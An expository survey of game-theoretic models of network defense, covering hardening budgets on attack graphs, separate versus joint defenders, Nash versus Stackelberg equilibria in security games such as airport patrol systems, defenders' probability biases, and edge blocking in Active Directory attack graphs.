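Much of this depends on the exponential formula. Under that formula, if there is one target and every attack on an unprotected step is certain to succeed, a defender never gains by spending outside a minimum cut. In *Network defense and behavioral biases*, Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021) consider a defender with a budget of 24 and two attack paths that share one link and have two further links each. If hardening follows the exponential formula, all 24 units belong on the shared link. If x units instead stop an attack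 with probability (x/70)^0.4, the first unit on any link already stops 18% of attacks, and the best allocation puts about 15.6 units on the shared link and 2.1 on each of the other four. Deciding which curve better fits, say, a mail server would take evidence, and Woods and colleagues note that outsiders have little because firms keep their security spending confidential.

### A gateway with nothing to lose

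The machines on an attack path often have different owners. Two neighbouring utilities may buy control equipment from the same vendor, and an intruder who breaks into the vendor's systems can go on to attack both.

Suppose a gateway leads to three machines, each worth 10 to its owner. The gateway's owner loses nothing if an intruder passes through it. Hardening costs 1 per unit, an attacker always succeeds at an unprotected step, and each of the three machines is a target.

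The gateway's owner spends nothing. Each machine's owner then spends x on hardening and expects to lose 10·e^(−x). Each gains by spending more until one more unit would reduce the expected loss by exactly one unit, which happens when 10·e^(−x) = 1, so x = ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Each machine's owner therefore spends 2.30 and expects to lose 1.

A planner who cares about all three machines would start with the gateway, where each unit protects machines worth 30 in total. The planner would stop adding units there when 30·e^(−x) = 1, which gives x = ln 30 ≈ 3.40. After that, a unit spent on any single machine would save at most a third of its cost, so the planner spends nothing on the individual machines.

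| | On the gateway | On each machine | Total hardening | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate owners | 0 | 2.30 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| One machine's owner pays for the gateway | 2.30 | 0 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Joint planner | 3.40 | 0 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4.4 |

The middle row is possible only if the gateway's owner lets others pay for hardening it. Both this row and the first are equilibria, since nobody gains by changing alone. An owner who moves 2.30 from their own machine to the gateway gains nothing, because their machine is only as safe as before. The two neighbours get all the benefit and can stop spending. Even then, the owner who pays spends less on the gateway than the planner would, because they count only their own loss of 10.

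If the three owners agree to harden the gateway as the planner would and split the cost equally, each bears 1.47 instead of 3.30. They need an agreement because each would otherwise cut their contribution.

### Whether separate owners settle on anything

Hota and colleagues prove that a version of this game where each owner has a fixed budget, instead of paying a price per unit, always has an equilibrium in which no owner randomises. Each owner's expected loss is a convex function of their own spending, whatever the others spend, and Rosen's 1965 theorem guarantees an equilibrium for such games when each player's options form a bounded range without gaps.

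To find an equilibrium, they let the owners take turns, each choosing the best response to what the others currently spend, until no owner wants to change. This converged in every experiment, but they could not prove that it always will, partly because an owner's loss has kinks where one path overtakes another as the shortest.

The first case study has two utilities with similar control systems, a shared corporate network and a common equipment vendor. Their budgets always total 20 units. When the budgets are equal, the utilities acting separately do nearly as well as a central planner would. When one has most of the money, the total expected loss is much higher, but letting each utility harden the other's edges recovers part of the difference. A rich utility does this out of self-interest, because an intruder can reach it through its poor neighbour. In a second case study, of solar and car-charging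 equipment, separate owners also did worse relative to a central planner as their budgets became more unequal. The probabilities in both studies were random numbers, so only the pattern of the results is informative, not the size of the differences.

### When the attacker picks one victim

In the gateway example every machine comes under attack. Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta (2023), in *Attack and interception in networks*, study an attacker who chooses one target and one path to it, while each node's owner chooses how hard to defend. Intercepting attacks with probability x lowers an owner's payoff by x²/2, and an owner loses the node's value only if the attack was aimed at that node. An attack can be intercepted at any node on its path, so each owner's defense also protects the nodes that come after it.

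In equilibrium each owner's interception probability is a product of three things:

x = (chance that the attacker aims at this node) × (chance that the attack gets that far) × (worth of the node).

An owner spends nothing on a node the attacker never targets, even if every attack passes through it. Owners later on the path spend less when earlier owners intercept more. In the example network, four separate owners of W, V, F and A would all spend nothing if the database were the only node with any value.

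Bloch and colleagues give an example with four machines in a row, where the attacker must pass through each to reach the next. The first three are worth almost the same, and the last is worth about twice as much.

| Machine | Worth | Interception, separate owners | Interception, joint defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.241 | 0 | 0.217 |
| 3 | 0.242 | 0 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.217 |

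With separate owners, the attacker always targets the last machine and passes three unprotected ones on the way. The last owner stops half the attacks, at a high cost, but the attacker's expected gain of 0.25 is still more than it would get from attacking any of the first three. A joint defender spreads protection across all four machines, including machines 2 and 3, which the attacker never targets. This cuts the attacker's gain to 0.18 and the defenders' total cost from 0.375 to 0.28.

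(Bloch and colleagues use airports as an illustration. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 entered the system in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London. They argue that the attackers counted on lax inspection at the airports along the way.)

Joint defence can leave some owners worse off. Suppose three machines in a row are worth 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. The first owner's cost rises from 0.116 to 0.197 under joint defence, because the planner has them intercept half of all attacks, mostly for the benefit of the other two. If the middle machine is worth 0.78 instead, the first owner's cost falls from 0.170 to 0.145. When every machine in the row is a target under both separate and joint defence, joint defence always lowers the owners' combined cost by enough to compensate the first owner. A joint scheme may therefore have to pay the first owner to take part.

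Separate owners can also react to each other in ways that make an extra route bad for the attacker. With two machines in a row, worth 0.25 and 0.8, adding a direct link from the attacker to the second machine lowers the attacker's expected gain from 0.2428 to 0.2420. The second owner can no longer count on the first to stop some of the attacks and so defends a little more. This makes the first machine a more attractive target, so its owner defends more as well. (Bloch and colleagues print 0.2456 for the first figure, which doesn't satisfy their own equations. The corrected figure makes the drop smaller, but the gain still falls.) When a single defender protects the whole row, an extra link from the attacker never hurts the attacker.

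### Computing the equilibrium of separate owners

As long as no two nodes have the same worth, Bloch and colleagues show that the game has essentially one equilibrium. Once it is known which nodes the attacker aims at, a few equations give everything else. The hard part is finding that set, and they had no efficient method for a general network. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński (2023), in *Computation of Nash Equilibria of Attack and Defense Games on Networks*, supplied one:

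1. Find the linkers, which are nodes with no direct link to the attacker whose neighbours are all worth more than they are. The attacker never aims at a linker, because stopping one step earlier pays more and is at least as likely to work. Remove each linker and join up its neighbours.
2. Number the remaining nodes from least to most valuable. The attacker can now reach every node by a path of rising worth, and it follows that the targets are always the nodes from some number k upwards.
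3. Try each k in turn. For the nodes from k upwards, draw a tree with one route to each. A node that the attacker can reach without crossing another target gets a direct route, and any other node gets a route through its least valuable neighbour. (The attacker must do equally well at every target, so the less valuable ones must be the easier ones to get past.)
4. Find the attacker's gain U at which the probabilities of attacking each node add up to 1. The right k is the one for which U lies between the worth of node k − 1 and the worth of node k.

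The row of four machines has no linkers. Setting k = 3 gives a U above 0.242, which is impossible because the attacker can't gain more than 0.242 by attacking a machine worth 0.242. The values 1 and 2 fail the same way. With k = 4, the equation is 2 × (1 − 2U) = 1, so U = 0.25, which lies between 0.242 and 0.5.

The running time grows at most with the fourth power of the number of nodes. The method depends on owners acting separately. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński note that coordinated defenders might well protect a linker that is the only way to something valuable, in which case removing it from the network would be a mistake.

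### How people spend a hardening budget

This assumes that owners calculate correctly. Woods and colleagues tested that assumption with 91 students, who each had 24 units to spread over the links of a small attack graph. A computer was then given the allocation and attacked along the weakest path. The students played ten rounds on each of five graphs and earned money if they stopped the attack in a randomly chosen round.

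The researchers expected defenders to spread their units too widely, because many people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Under a common formula for this bias, set to a strong but plausible level, a 5% chance feels like 18% and a 73% chance feels like 57%. In the first graph, which has a shared link, a single unit on a link stops an attack with probability 0.05, and 24 units stop it with probability 0.73. To a biased defender, the first unit on each link therefore seems to add a lot of protection, and the last few on the shared link seem to add little. Spreading the 24 units, with five on each of the four side links and four on the shared one, lowers the probability of stopping the attack from 0.73 to 0.54.

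To measure the bias separately, the researchers had each student play the attacker. In one choice, the two steps of the first path had success probabilities of 0.42 and 0.41, and those of the second had 0.06 and 1. The first path succeeds 17% of the time and the second 6%, but somebody with enough bias prefers the second.

The measured bias correlated with how students allocated their units, but it also did so in a graph where it should have made no difference, so probability weighting can't fully explain their choices. Sorting the students by behaviour showed that some spread their units evenly over every link, and some preferred to stop the attacker early or late on the path. Neither habit has any benefit. The students saw only whether the attack had succeeded, so stopping it early or late could not shorten or prolong the suspense.

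*Morshed* (Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) reports a related experiment with 145 students and two graphs. On the graph with a shared link, 27% of the students put their whole budget on that link, which is the best choice. The other graph has the same shape as the example network, with two separate routes and a link across from one to the other, like the link from W to A. The best choice there is to spend nothing on the cross link, because any unit spent on it leaves less for the two main routes, and the attacker takes the weaker of those. Only 29% of the students spent nothing on it.

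Abdallah and colleagues also calculate how much the bias helps the attacker. Suppose an attacker has to cross a first link, then two links on either an upper or a lower branch, then a last link. An unbiased defender with 3 units puts them all on the first and last links, leaving the attacker a chance of e^(−3), or 5%. A defender with the bias puts 1 unit on each of those two links and 0.25 on each of the four branch links, so each path has 2.5 units and the attacker's chance is 8%. With 6 units, the chances are 0.25% and 0.67%. As the budget grows, the ratio between the two chances grows exponentially, although the difference in percentage points shrinks. Abdallah, Woods and Cason (2026), in *Selfish or Malicious*, find the same exponential growth in a wider setting, where some owners try to do everyone as much damage as possible.

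In *Morshed*'s simulations on models of six real systems, a badly biased defender's expected loss was 2.4 to 18.7 times that of an unbiased one. These ratios depend on converting severity scores into attack probabilities, a questionable step that other attack graphs share. A milder assumption is that people make random errors but make the more harmful ones less often. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Human Decision-making in Interdependent Security Games* (Azim, 2025) models owners this way and derives an upper limit on how much their errors harm the group.

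Students aren't security managers, but Abdallah and colleagues cite a review of 13 studies that compared students with professionals. Nine found no difference in behaviour, and only one found that the professionals were closer to the theory. They also cite work showing that security professionals misjudge probabilities about as much as other people do. None of this work tested professionals on the hardening problem itself, and a professional with a working solver could use it instead of guessing.

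The students in *Morshed* improved slightly with practice, moving about one unit out of 24 to the shared link over ten rounds. In the researchers' simulations, a defender who gradually favours whatever allocation has worked best so far needs about 100 rounds to settle on the right one with a probability above 0.9. Few organisations face that many attacks on the same network.

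## Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

Whether a Nash or a Stackelberg equilibrium fits depends on how much the attacker can find out about the defense. A defender who can fully protect one machine a night has reason to hide which one, while a defender who hardens machines gradually does not need to keep the plan secret.

### What the attacker can see

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, study an attacker who picks a route past sensors, and separate three cases:

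- **The attacker sees nothing.** Both sides in effect choose at the same time, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium.
- **The attacker knows the probabilities but not tonight's draw.** The defender has committed to a mixed strategy, meaning that the defender fixed it first and will keep to it. The solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender commits to the strategy that works out best once the attacker has responded to it.
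- **The attacker sees the placement itself.** The defender still moves first, but can only commit to a definite allocation.

On the example network, with one perfect protection, the cases compare as follows.

| The attacker knows | Defender's best strategy | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Coin toss between W and V | 1/2 |
| The probabilities | Coin toss between W and V | 1/2 |
| Tonight's protected machine | Any machine, all equally bad | 1 |

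Knowing about the coin doesn't help the attacker, and the same holds, as *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) notes, in every two-player zero-sum game.

The defender therefore has to hide each night's placement but doesn't have to hide the probabilities used to choose it. Lin and colleagues explain that randomising doesn't help if the attacker sees the placement before choosing a route, because the defender's expected result is then an average of the results of individual placements, which can't be better than the best of them.

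The value of a second protection also depends on whether the attacker can see the draw. If the draw is hidden, the k/m rule gives every protection the same value, up to the size of the smallest cut. If it is visible, the attacker always succeeds unless the defender can protect the whole cut. On the example network, two hidden protections are worth 1/2 each, but if they are visible, the first is worth nothing and the second stops every attack.

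*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* considers only fixed placements, on the grounds that companies need clear decisions and find randomised ones hard to carry out. Its small example has two short routes, through B or C, that each succeed with probability 0.80, and a long route through D and E that succeeds with probability 0.35. The defender protects one of the four nodes. If the attacker can see which node is protected, they succeed with probability 0.80 whichever one it is. An attacker who thinks all four equally likely, and so takes the route through B, succeeds with probability 0.60 on average over the four placements. If the defender instead chose between B and C by a coin toss and hid the result, the attacker would succeed with probability 0.40 on either short route and 0.35 on the long one, so their best chance would be half what it is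 against a fixed placement they can see.

On some other networks, the attacker's reconnaissance does not hurt the defender. The same work models a mobile warehouse robot whose attack graph has 16 nodes and only a few routes to each target. The defender's placements and the attacker's chances of success were the same whether the attacker was fully informed, partly informed or blind. Once the defender protects the bottlenecks, reconnaissance is of little use to the attacker.

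### When the payoffs are not opposed

Outside zero-sum games, a player can gain by committing to a strategy first. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) shows this with a game in which each player has two choices. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

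If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays a, which gives the leader 1 more than b whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is c, so (a, c) is the only Nash equilibrium, and the leader gets 1.

If the leader instead commits to b, the follower's best response is d, and the leader gets 2. The leader can do better still by committing to a mixture that plays a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p. The follower expects p from c and 1 − p from d, so it plays d whenever p is below 1/2. The leader then gets 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which rises towards 2.5 as p approaches 1/2.

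The leader gains because its commitment leads the follower to switch from c to d. But once the follower has settled on d, the leader would rather play a every time and get 3. A follower who expects this will play c, and the leader gets only 1 again, so commitment helps the leader only if the follower believes the leader will keep to it.

The calculation also shows how to compute a Stackelberg equilibrium in general. For each choice the follower might make, we find the leader's best mixture among those that make that choice a best response, and then take the mixture that gives the leader the best result. Here, the leader can get at most 1 when the follower chooses c, which requires p to be at least 1/2, and at most 2.5 when the follower chooses d, which requires p to be at most 1/2, so the leader takes the second. Finding each mixture is a linear program, so the method is fast when there are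 few enough choices to list. Large attack graphs have too many, and Lin and colleagues prove that finding the best mixed strategy to commit to is NP-hard in their path game.

The payoffs of a defender and an intruder may not be opposed. Korzhyk and colleagues cite Vicki Bier's point that an attacker also cares about the cost of mounting an attack and its propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender. Both sides can even gain from the same change, such as an attacker switching from a sensitive, well-defended target to an open one that the defender hardly minds losing.

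*A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) models the defense of a mobile network as a path game. The defender first publicly commits to a network design and security controls, and pays for them. The attacker then picks a path and an effort level a, and gains a times the path's exposure, minus the cost of the effort. The attacker always picks the most exposed path. If effort a costs a²/2, the attacker's best effort equals the exposure, so the defender's loss from the attack is the exposure squared. Halving the highest exposure therefore cuts this loss to a quarter, because the attacker also halves their effort.

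The two sides' payoffs are still opposed if they differ only in scale. If stealing the database costs the company a million and earns the thief ten thousand, the company still wants to minimize the probability of theft and the thief wants to maximize it. Lin and colleagues prove that Nash and Stackelberg payoffs are equal whenever the defender's payoffs are the attacker's multiplied by the same negative constant for every target. The Nash and Stackelberg payoffs differ when the two sides rank targets differently, or when one side has costs that the other doesn't care about.

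### Airport checkpoints and air marshals

Much of the theory of commitment in security comes from target-based security games, in which the attacker picks one target rather than a path, and the defender's resources cover some of the targets. Each side's payoff depends only on which target the attacker picks and whether it is covered. Covering that target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

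ARMOR and IRIS are security systems that compute Stackelberg strategies. ARMOR places checkpoints and assigns dog teams to terminals at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS assigns air marshals to flights. According to *Stackelberg Security Games*, by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, the airport has used ARMOR since 2007 and the marshals have used IRIS since 2009.

A dog team at the airport covers one terminal, but an air marshal has to fly a tour that ends where it began, so one marshal covers at least two flights. Korzhyk and colleagues use the term "schedule" for a set of targets that one resource covers together.

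In a path game, the attacker must also reach the target, and the defender protects machines along the way. If protection is perfect, the game still fits the target model, with each path as a target and each machine as a schedule that covers every path through it. On the example network, protecting W covers the paths W-F and W-A.

Several results of Korzhyk and colleagues therefore carry over to paths. Even when the payoffs are not opposed, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly the minimax strategies, and any of the defender's equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's. Their proof turns the game into a zero-sum one by keeping the attacker's payoffs and reweighting the probabilities with which the attacker picks each target. Surprisingly, the defender's Nash strategy therefore depends on what the targets are worth to the attacker, not to the defender. For imperfect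 sensors, Lin and colleagues prove that if each attack follows a single route, the attacker's payoff in any Nash equilibrium is the minimax value.

When a defender can't tell whether the attacker is watching, it matters whether the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that it is whenever every subset of a schedule is itself a schedule, meaning that the defender can always choose to cover fewer targets.

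The proof shows what the condition is for. Suppose a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker more than the minimax value. Then:

1. Take a minimax strategy, which covers the attacker's favourite targets more heavily than the supposed Stackelberg strategy does.
2. Lower the coverage of those favourites very slightly, until they are just barely better for the attacker than everything else. The condition guarantees that the defender can do this one target at a time.
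3. The attacker still picks one of the same favourites, and the defender now covers every one of them more heavily than before.

The defender is better off, so the original strategy was not a Stackelberg strategy after all.

ARMOR meets the condition, because each resource covers one target and the only smaller set is the empty set. IRIS doesn't, because a marshal can't skip a leg of a tour. Korzhyk and colleagues remark that a marshal could in principle fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but attackers would have to believe that the marshal wouldn't intervene in a hijacking.

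*Coincidence analysis of Stackelberg and Nash equilibria in three-player leader-follower security games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) looks for conditions under which the two equilibria coincide, since the leader-follower arrangement may not hold in practice.

### A gateway that covers too much

A network version of one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples shows what happens without the condition. Two servers sit behind a gateway, and the defender can protect either the gateway, which covers both servers, or equipment elsewhere that no attacker wants, but not both. The defender would welcome an attack on server 1, perhaps because it holds only fake files.

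| | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Server 2 | 4 | 3 | −3 | −2 |

If the defender protects the gateway with probability c, the attacker expects 5 − 3c from server 1 and 4 − c from server 2. Server 1 is at least as good a target when c ≤ 1/2. A defender who can commit therefore protects the gateway with probability 1/2, the attacker attacks server 1, and the defender gets 9.5.

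If the attacker can't observe the strategy, this plan no longer works. Nobody attacks the equipment elsewhere, so the defender gains by protecting the gateway every night. The attacker then prefers server 2, and the defender gets −2.

If the defender can also protect server 2 by itself, it can protect the gateway with probability 2/3 and server 2 alone with probability 1/3. The attacker then expects a payoff of 3 from attacking either server, and if it picks server 1, the defender expects 9 + 2/3. This is the defender's best strategy to commit to, and it is also a Nash strategy.

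Path games rarely give the defender that much freedom. For every machine and every group of paths through it, the defender would need a protection that stops exactly that group. In the example network, protecting F stops only W-F and protecting V stops only V-A, but no protection stops only W-A. The condition would hold there if the defender could also protect the connection from W to A. The condition also fails for three servers behind one gateway, because protecting the gateway covers all three, protecting a server covers only that server, and no protection covers exactly two.

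Software is more flexible than an air marshal, so a filter at the gateway could inspect the traffic to two servers and ignore the third. But the defender would then have to let through an intruder whom the filter could have caught, and the attacker would have to believe that the defender would do this, which is also the problem with a marshal in civilian clothes.

A path game can fail the condition and still have a Stackelberg strategy that is a Nash strategy. With a single target and no costs for the attacker, the game is zero-sum up to a rescaling of payoffs, so the defender's Stackelberg and Nash strategies always coincide. Korzhyk and colleagues also measured how often the two differ in 1,000 random ten-target games per setting. When each schedule covered two or three targets and the defender could not cover only some of them, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer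 than 6% of games, and the share fell to zero as the number of schedules grew. They drew the schedules at random, but a network's layout determines how its schedules overlap, so the rate on attack graphs could be different.

### Attacks on several targets at once

The theorem also assumes that each attack hits one target, but intruders in a computer network often hit several. Someone who has copied the customer records from the file server can go on to the database, and ransomware encrypts whatever it reaches.

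Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which the result fails even though each resource covers only one target. There are three targets, of which the defender can protect one and the attacker hits two.

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | −10 | −11 | 1 | 3 |
| Target 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Target 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

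The defender loses heavily if target 1 is attacked, whether or not it is covered. A defender who can commit to a strategy covers target 1 with probability 2/3 and targets 2 and 3 with probability 1/6 each, which makes each target worth 5/3 to the attacker. Covering target 1 slightly more than this leads the attacker to choose targets 2 and 3 instead, and the defender loses about 5 in total.

If the attacker can't see the defender's strategy, covering target 1 doesn't deter an attack. It saves the defender only 1 when an attack comes, while covering target 2 or 3 saves 3. The attacker hits at least one of those two with probability 1/2 or more, so the defender always does better by covering that one and leaving target 1 uncovered. The attacker hits target 1 every time, and the defender loses 12.5.

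In the random games, the defender's Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy much more often when the attacker could hit two or three targets. Whether the attacker can see the defender's strategy therefore matters when one attack can hit several targets, unless the payoffs are opposed in the sense of Lin and colleagues.

### Who breaks the ties

Stackelberg calculations tend to end with the follower indifferent between options. In the game with two choices each, the leader does best with p = 1/2, where the follower gets the same payoff from c and d. The leader gets 2.5 if the follower picks d, but only 0.5 if the follower picks c.

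The usual solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent follower picks whatever is best for the leader. If an indifferent follower instead picks whatever is worst for the leader, there may be no solution. The leader gets 2.49 at p = 0.49 and 2.499 at p = 0.499, but only 0.5 at p = 1/2. Any p below 1/2 can be improved by moving closer to 1/2, so no best choice exists. Lin and colleagues prove that the same can happen in their path game.

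Sinha and colleagues defend the favourable assumption by arguing that the leader can usually make the follower strictly prefer the desired response by moving slightly away from the tie. In the example network, suppose again that the customer records on the file server are worth 2 to the attacker and the database is worth 1, and that each attack targets one of them. The company, however, would lose 1 if the records leaked and 10 if the database did.

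If the defender protects W with probability r and V otherwise, the attacker expects 2(1 − r) from the records and r from the database through V-A. These are equal at r = 2/3. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker then goes for the records, and the company expects to lose 1/3. If the attacker chose the database instead, the company would expect to lose 6.67. So the defender should lower r a little. At r = 0.65, the attacker prefers the records, expecting 0.70 from them and 0.65 from the database, and the company expects to lose 0.35.

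(Protecting W with probability 2/3 is also the defender's Nash strategy. But in the Nash equilibrium the attacker sometimes goes for the database, with probability 1/11, and the company expects to lose 0.91. The theorem of Korzhyk and colleagues makes the strategies coincide, not the payoffs.)

A very small margin relies on the defender knowing exactly what the records are worth to the attacker. If they are worth 1.8 instead of 2, the attacker switches to the database when r = 0.65, and the expected loss rises from 0.35 to 6.5. Lowering r to 0.6 raises the expected loss from an attack on the records only to 0.40, and the attacker keeps targeting the records as long as they are worth more than 1.5.

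Sometimes the defender cannot make the attacker strictly prefer the target that is less damaging to lose. Suppose two servers sit behind one gateway, the attacker values them equally, and the defender can protect the gateway but neither server by itself. The company loses 1 if the first server is compromised and 10 if the second is. Whatever the defender does, the two servers stay equally attractive. If the defender protects the gateway half the time, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium predicts a loss of 0.5 because it assumes the attacker chooses the first server. But the attacker has no reason to prefer that server, and the loss may be 5. This is a weakness of the concept in networks, where one protection often covers several targets. The defender can check for it by also calculating the loss when the attacker breaks ties in the way that is worst for the defender.

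### Which concept fits an intrusion

Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, gives the usual argument for the Stackelberg model. The defender has to act every day, while the attacker can watch until the defender's frequencies are clear, so the defender gains a reputation for a particular mixed strategy. This argument fits airport security well. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, likewise attributes the model's popularity to the assumption that attackers do surveillance first, and warns that the model may be inappropriate when both sides move at once.

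An intruder outside a company network may be able to tell which servers demand a second login step, but not which server's logs an analyst read last night. Conitzer models this by grouping together the defender's choices that look the same from outside. The defender can build a reputation for how often it uses each group, but nobody can check which choice it makes within a group, so there it does whatever suits it best at the time. If all the choices look alike, the result is a Nash equilibrium, and if every choice looks different, it is the ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium. In one of Conitzer's examples with four choices, the leader gets a payoff of 2 with no commitment, 6.5 with full commitment, and 3.5 when the choices form two pairs that look alike.

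Korzhyk and colleagues recount a debate about whether commitment still helps a leader when the follower observes it imperfectly. It began in 1995, when Kyle Bagwell questioned the value of committing to a pure strategy under these conditions. Later work found that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy keeps the advantage.

The Nash model suits an attacker who doesn't observe the defender's strategy before acting. Reconnaissance takes time and risks discovery, and Korzhyk and colleagues note that some attackers may act without it, especially when the protections are hard to see. But such an attacker has to infer the defender's strategy by computing the equilibrium, which real criminals surely don't do for a company's network. The inference also requires knowing the defender's payoffs, and Korzhyk and colleagues consider this much harder to justify than the Stackelberg assumption, under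 which the attacker needs to know only the strategy.

That objection is weaker than it looks when the payoffs are opposed, because the defender's Nash strategy then guarantees a limit on the defender's loss against any attacker, however ignorant. When the payoffs aren't opposed, the strategy still limits the attacker's gain but not the defender's loss. In the example with the records and the database, the attacker can gain at most 2/3, while the company may lose anything from 0.33 to 6.67.

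Korzhyk and colleagues model a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching. In their game, the attacker observes the defender's probabilities with some known chance and otherwise sees nothing. If a Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium strategy in this game whatever that chance is. If not, the best strategy may be neither a Stackelberg nor a Nash strategy, and they leave efficient methods for finding it to future work.

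Neither Nash nor Stackelberg equilibrium suits protections that stay where they are, such as patches and firewall rules, because an intruder has time to find them. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* treats an attacker who knows the placement as the pessimistic case, in which the defender's secrecy has failed, but for fixed controls this is the normal case.

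Assuming that the attacker can see moving protections is a poor way to plan where to put them. On the example network, all four placements look equally useless under this assumption, so the defender has no reason to prefer W to F. But a defender who secretly tosses a coin to choose between W and V stops half of all attacks, while one who keeps choosing F stops only those that take W-F. A company that uses both fixed and moving protections can place the fixed ones first, assuming the attacker knows where they are, and then randomise the moving ones over the paths that are still open.

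## Blocking access in Active Directory networks

Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access in Windows networks, records the rights that users, computers and groups have over each other. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* reports that up to 90% of Fortune 500 companies use it. Members of the Domain Admins group control everything in the directory, so an intruder who takes over one of their accounts controls the whole network.

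Intruders usually start with an ordinary account, often from a phishing email. Suppose an intruder has the password of Ann, who belongs to a support group (a MemberOf edge) that administers a computer (an AdminTo edge). A Domain Admin has logged in to that computer (a HasSession edge), and Windows may have left login data in its memory, which the intruder can copy to take over the administrator's account. All three links probably exist for legitimate reasons.

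Microsoft advises companies to sort accounts and machines into tiers so that nothing in a lower tier controls anything in a higher one, and to keep administrators from using their powerful accounts on lower-tier machines. Real networks drift away from this. The same thesis cites a report that about 70% of users in the networks surveyed had at least one path to the top tier. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) describes networks in which every user was an administrator on every workstation, sometimes for years, and nobody noticed because the users never used those rights.

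SpecterOps dates the first release of its mapping tool, BloodHound, to 2016. Before that, attackers relied on experience and luck to explore these links. Now they can use BloodHound to find the path with the fewest steps to Domain Admins, and administrators can use it to find links worth removing. Because both sides already use path-finding software, a path game describes their contest unusually well.

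### A game with failure rates

*Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) models an attacker who can start from any of several entry nodes and wants to reach Domain Admins. Every edge e has a failure rate f(e). The defender can block up to b edges, by revoking an access right or by monitoring it, and a blocked edge always fails. Some edges cannot be blocked because the organisation needs them. The budget mostly represents staff time. If checking and blocking one edge takes an hour, an eight-hour day gives b = 8.

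The attacker knows the defender's strategy, picks the likeliest path, and gives up if a step fails. (Other models let the attacker try another edge after a failure, including *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (2025).) If the defender blocks edge e with probability B(e), the attacker looks for the path with the largest product of

(1 − f(e)) × (1 − B(e))

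over its edges. As before, taking logarithms turns this into a shortest-path problem, in which edge e now has the length

−ln(1 − f(e)) − ln(1 − B(e)).

The first term is the edge's ordinary length, and the second is the length that blocking adds. An edge that the defender always blocks has infinite length.

Guo and colleagues give a small example with three entry accounts. If the defender does nothing, the attack succeeds with probability 0.857 from the first account, 0.760 from the second and 0.903 from the third. The defender can block two edges, but not the last step, which is the only one the three routes share. The best fixed defence blocks the routes from the first and third accounts, leaving the attacker a 0.760 chance of success from the second.

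A defender can choose at random which of the three routes to leave open each day. Opening them with probabilities 0.325, 0.366 and 0.309 gives the attacker the same chance of success, v, on each route. If an attack along an open route succeeds with probability c, that route must be open with probability v/c. The three probabilities add up to 1, so v = 1/(1/0.857 + 1/0.760 + 1/0.903), or about 0.279.

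In that example, the defender needs to block only one edge on each route. When the defender might block several edges on the same path, multiplying the (1 − B) terms gives the correct chance that none of them is blocked only if the defender decides about each edge independently. If the defender chooses the edges jointly, the true chance can be higher or lower than this product, as with two protections on one path.

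Deciding each block independently also exceeds a strict budget on some days. A defender who wants exactly b blocks a day has to draw them jointly. Some sampling methods do this while keeping the true chance that a path is open at or below the product, so the model's figures don't understate the risk. The figures may be too low if the sampling method lacks this guarantee.

### Why short paths don't make the problem easy

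Attack paths in Active Directory tend to be short, which BloodHound's makers describe as "six degrees of domain admin". But Guo and colleagues prove that finding the best edges to block is NP-hard even if no path is longer than some fixed length. For fixed blocking, this follows from an older hardness result for removing the fewest edges so that every remaining path has at least five steps.

For randomised blocking, they use vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a diagram so that every line has a chosen point at one end. They turn each point into a chain with a left, a middle and a right edge, then add detours and cross-links between the chains of neighbouring points. They make some links so unreliable that a route needing two of them is harmless. To keep the attacker's chance of success negligible, the defender has to block either the one middle edge of each chain or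 its two outer edges. Two neighbouring chains can't both have only the middle edge blocked, because the attacker could then enter through one, cross over and leave through the other.

The points whose chains take two blocks must therefore form a vertex cover. For a triangle, whose smallest cover has two points, the defender needs 3 + 2 = 5 blocks. A fast method for the blocking game would also give good answers to vertex cover quickly, which no known method does. Randomising doesn't remove this difficulty, because the defender still has to block the chosen edges with probability close to 1.

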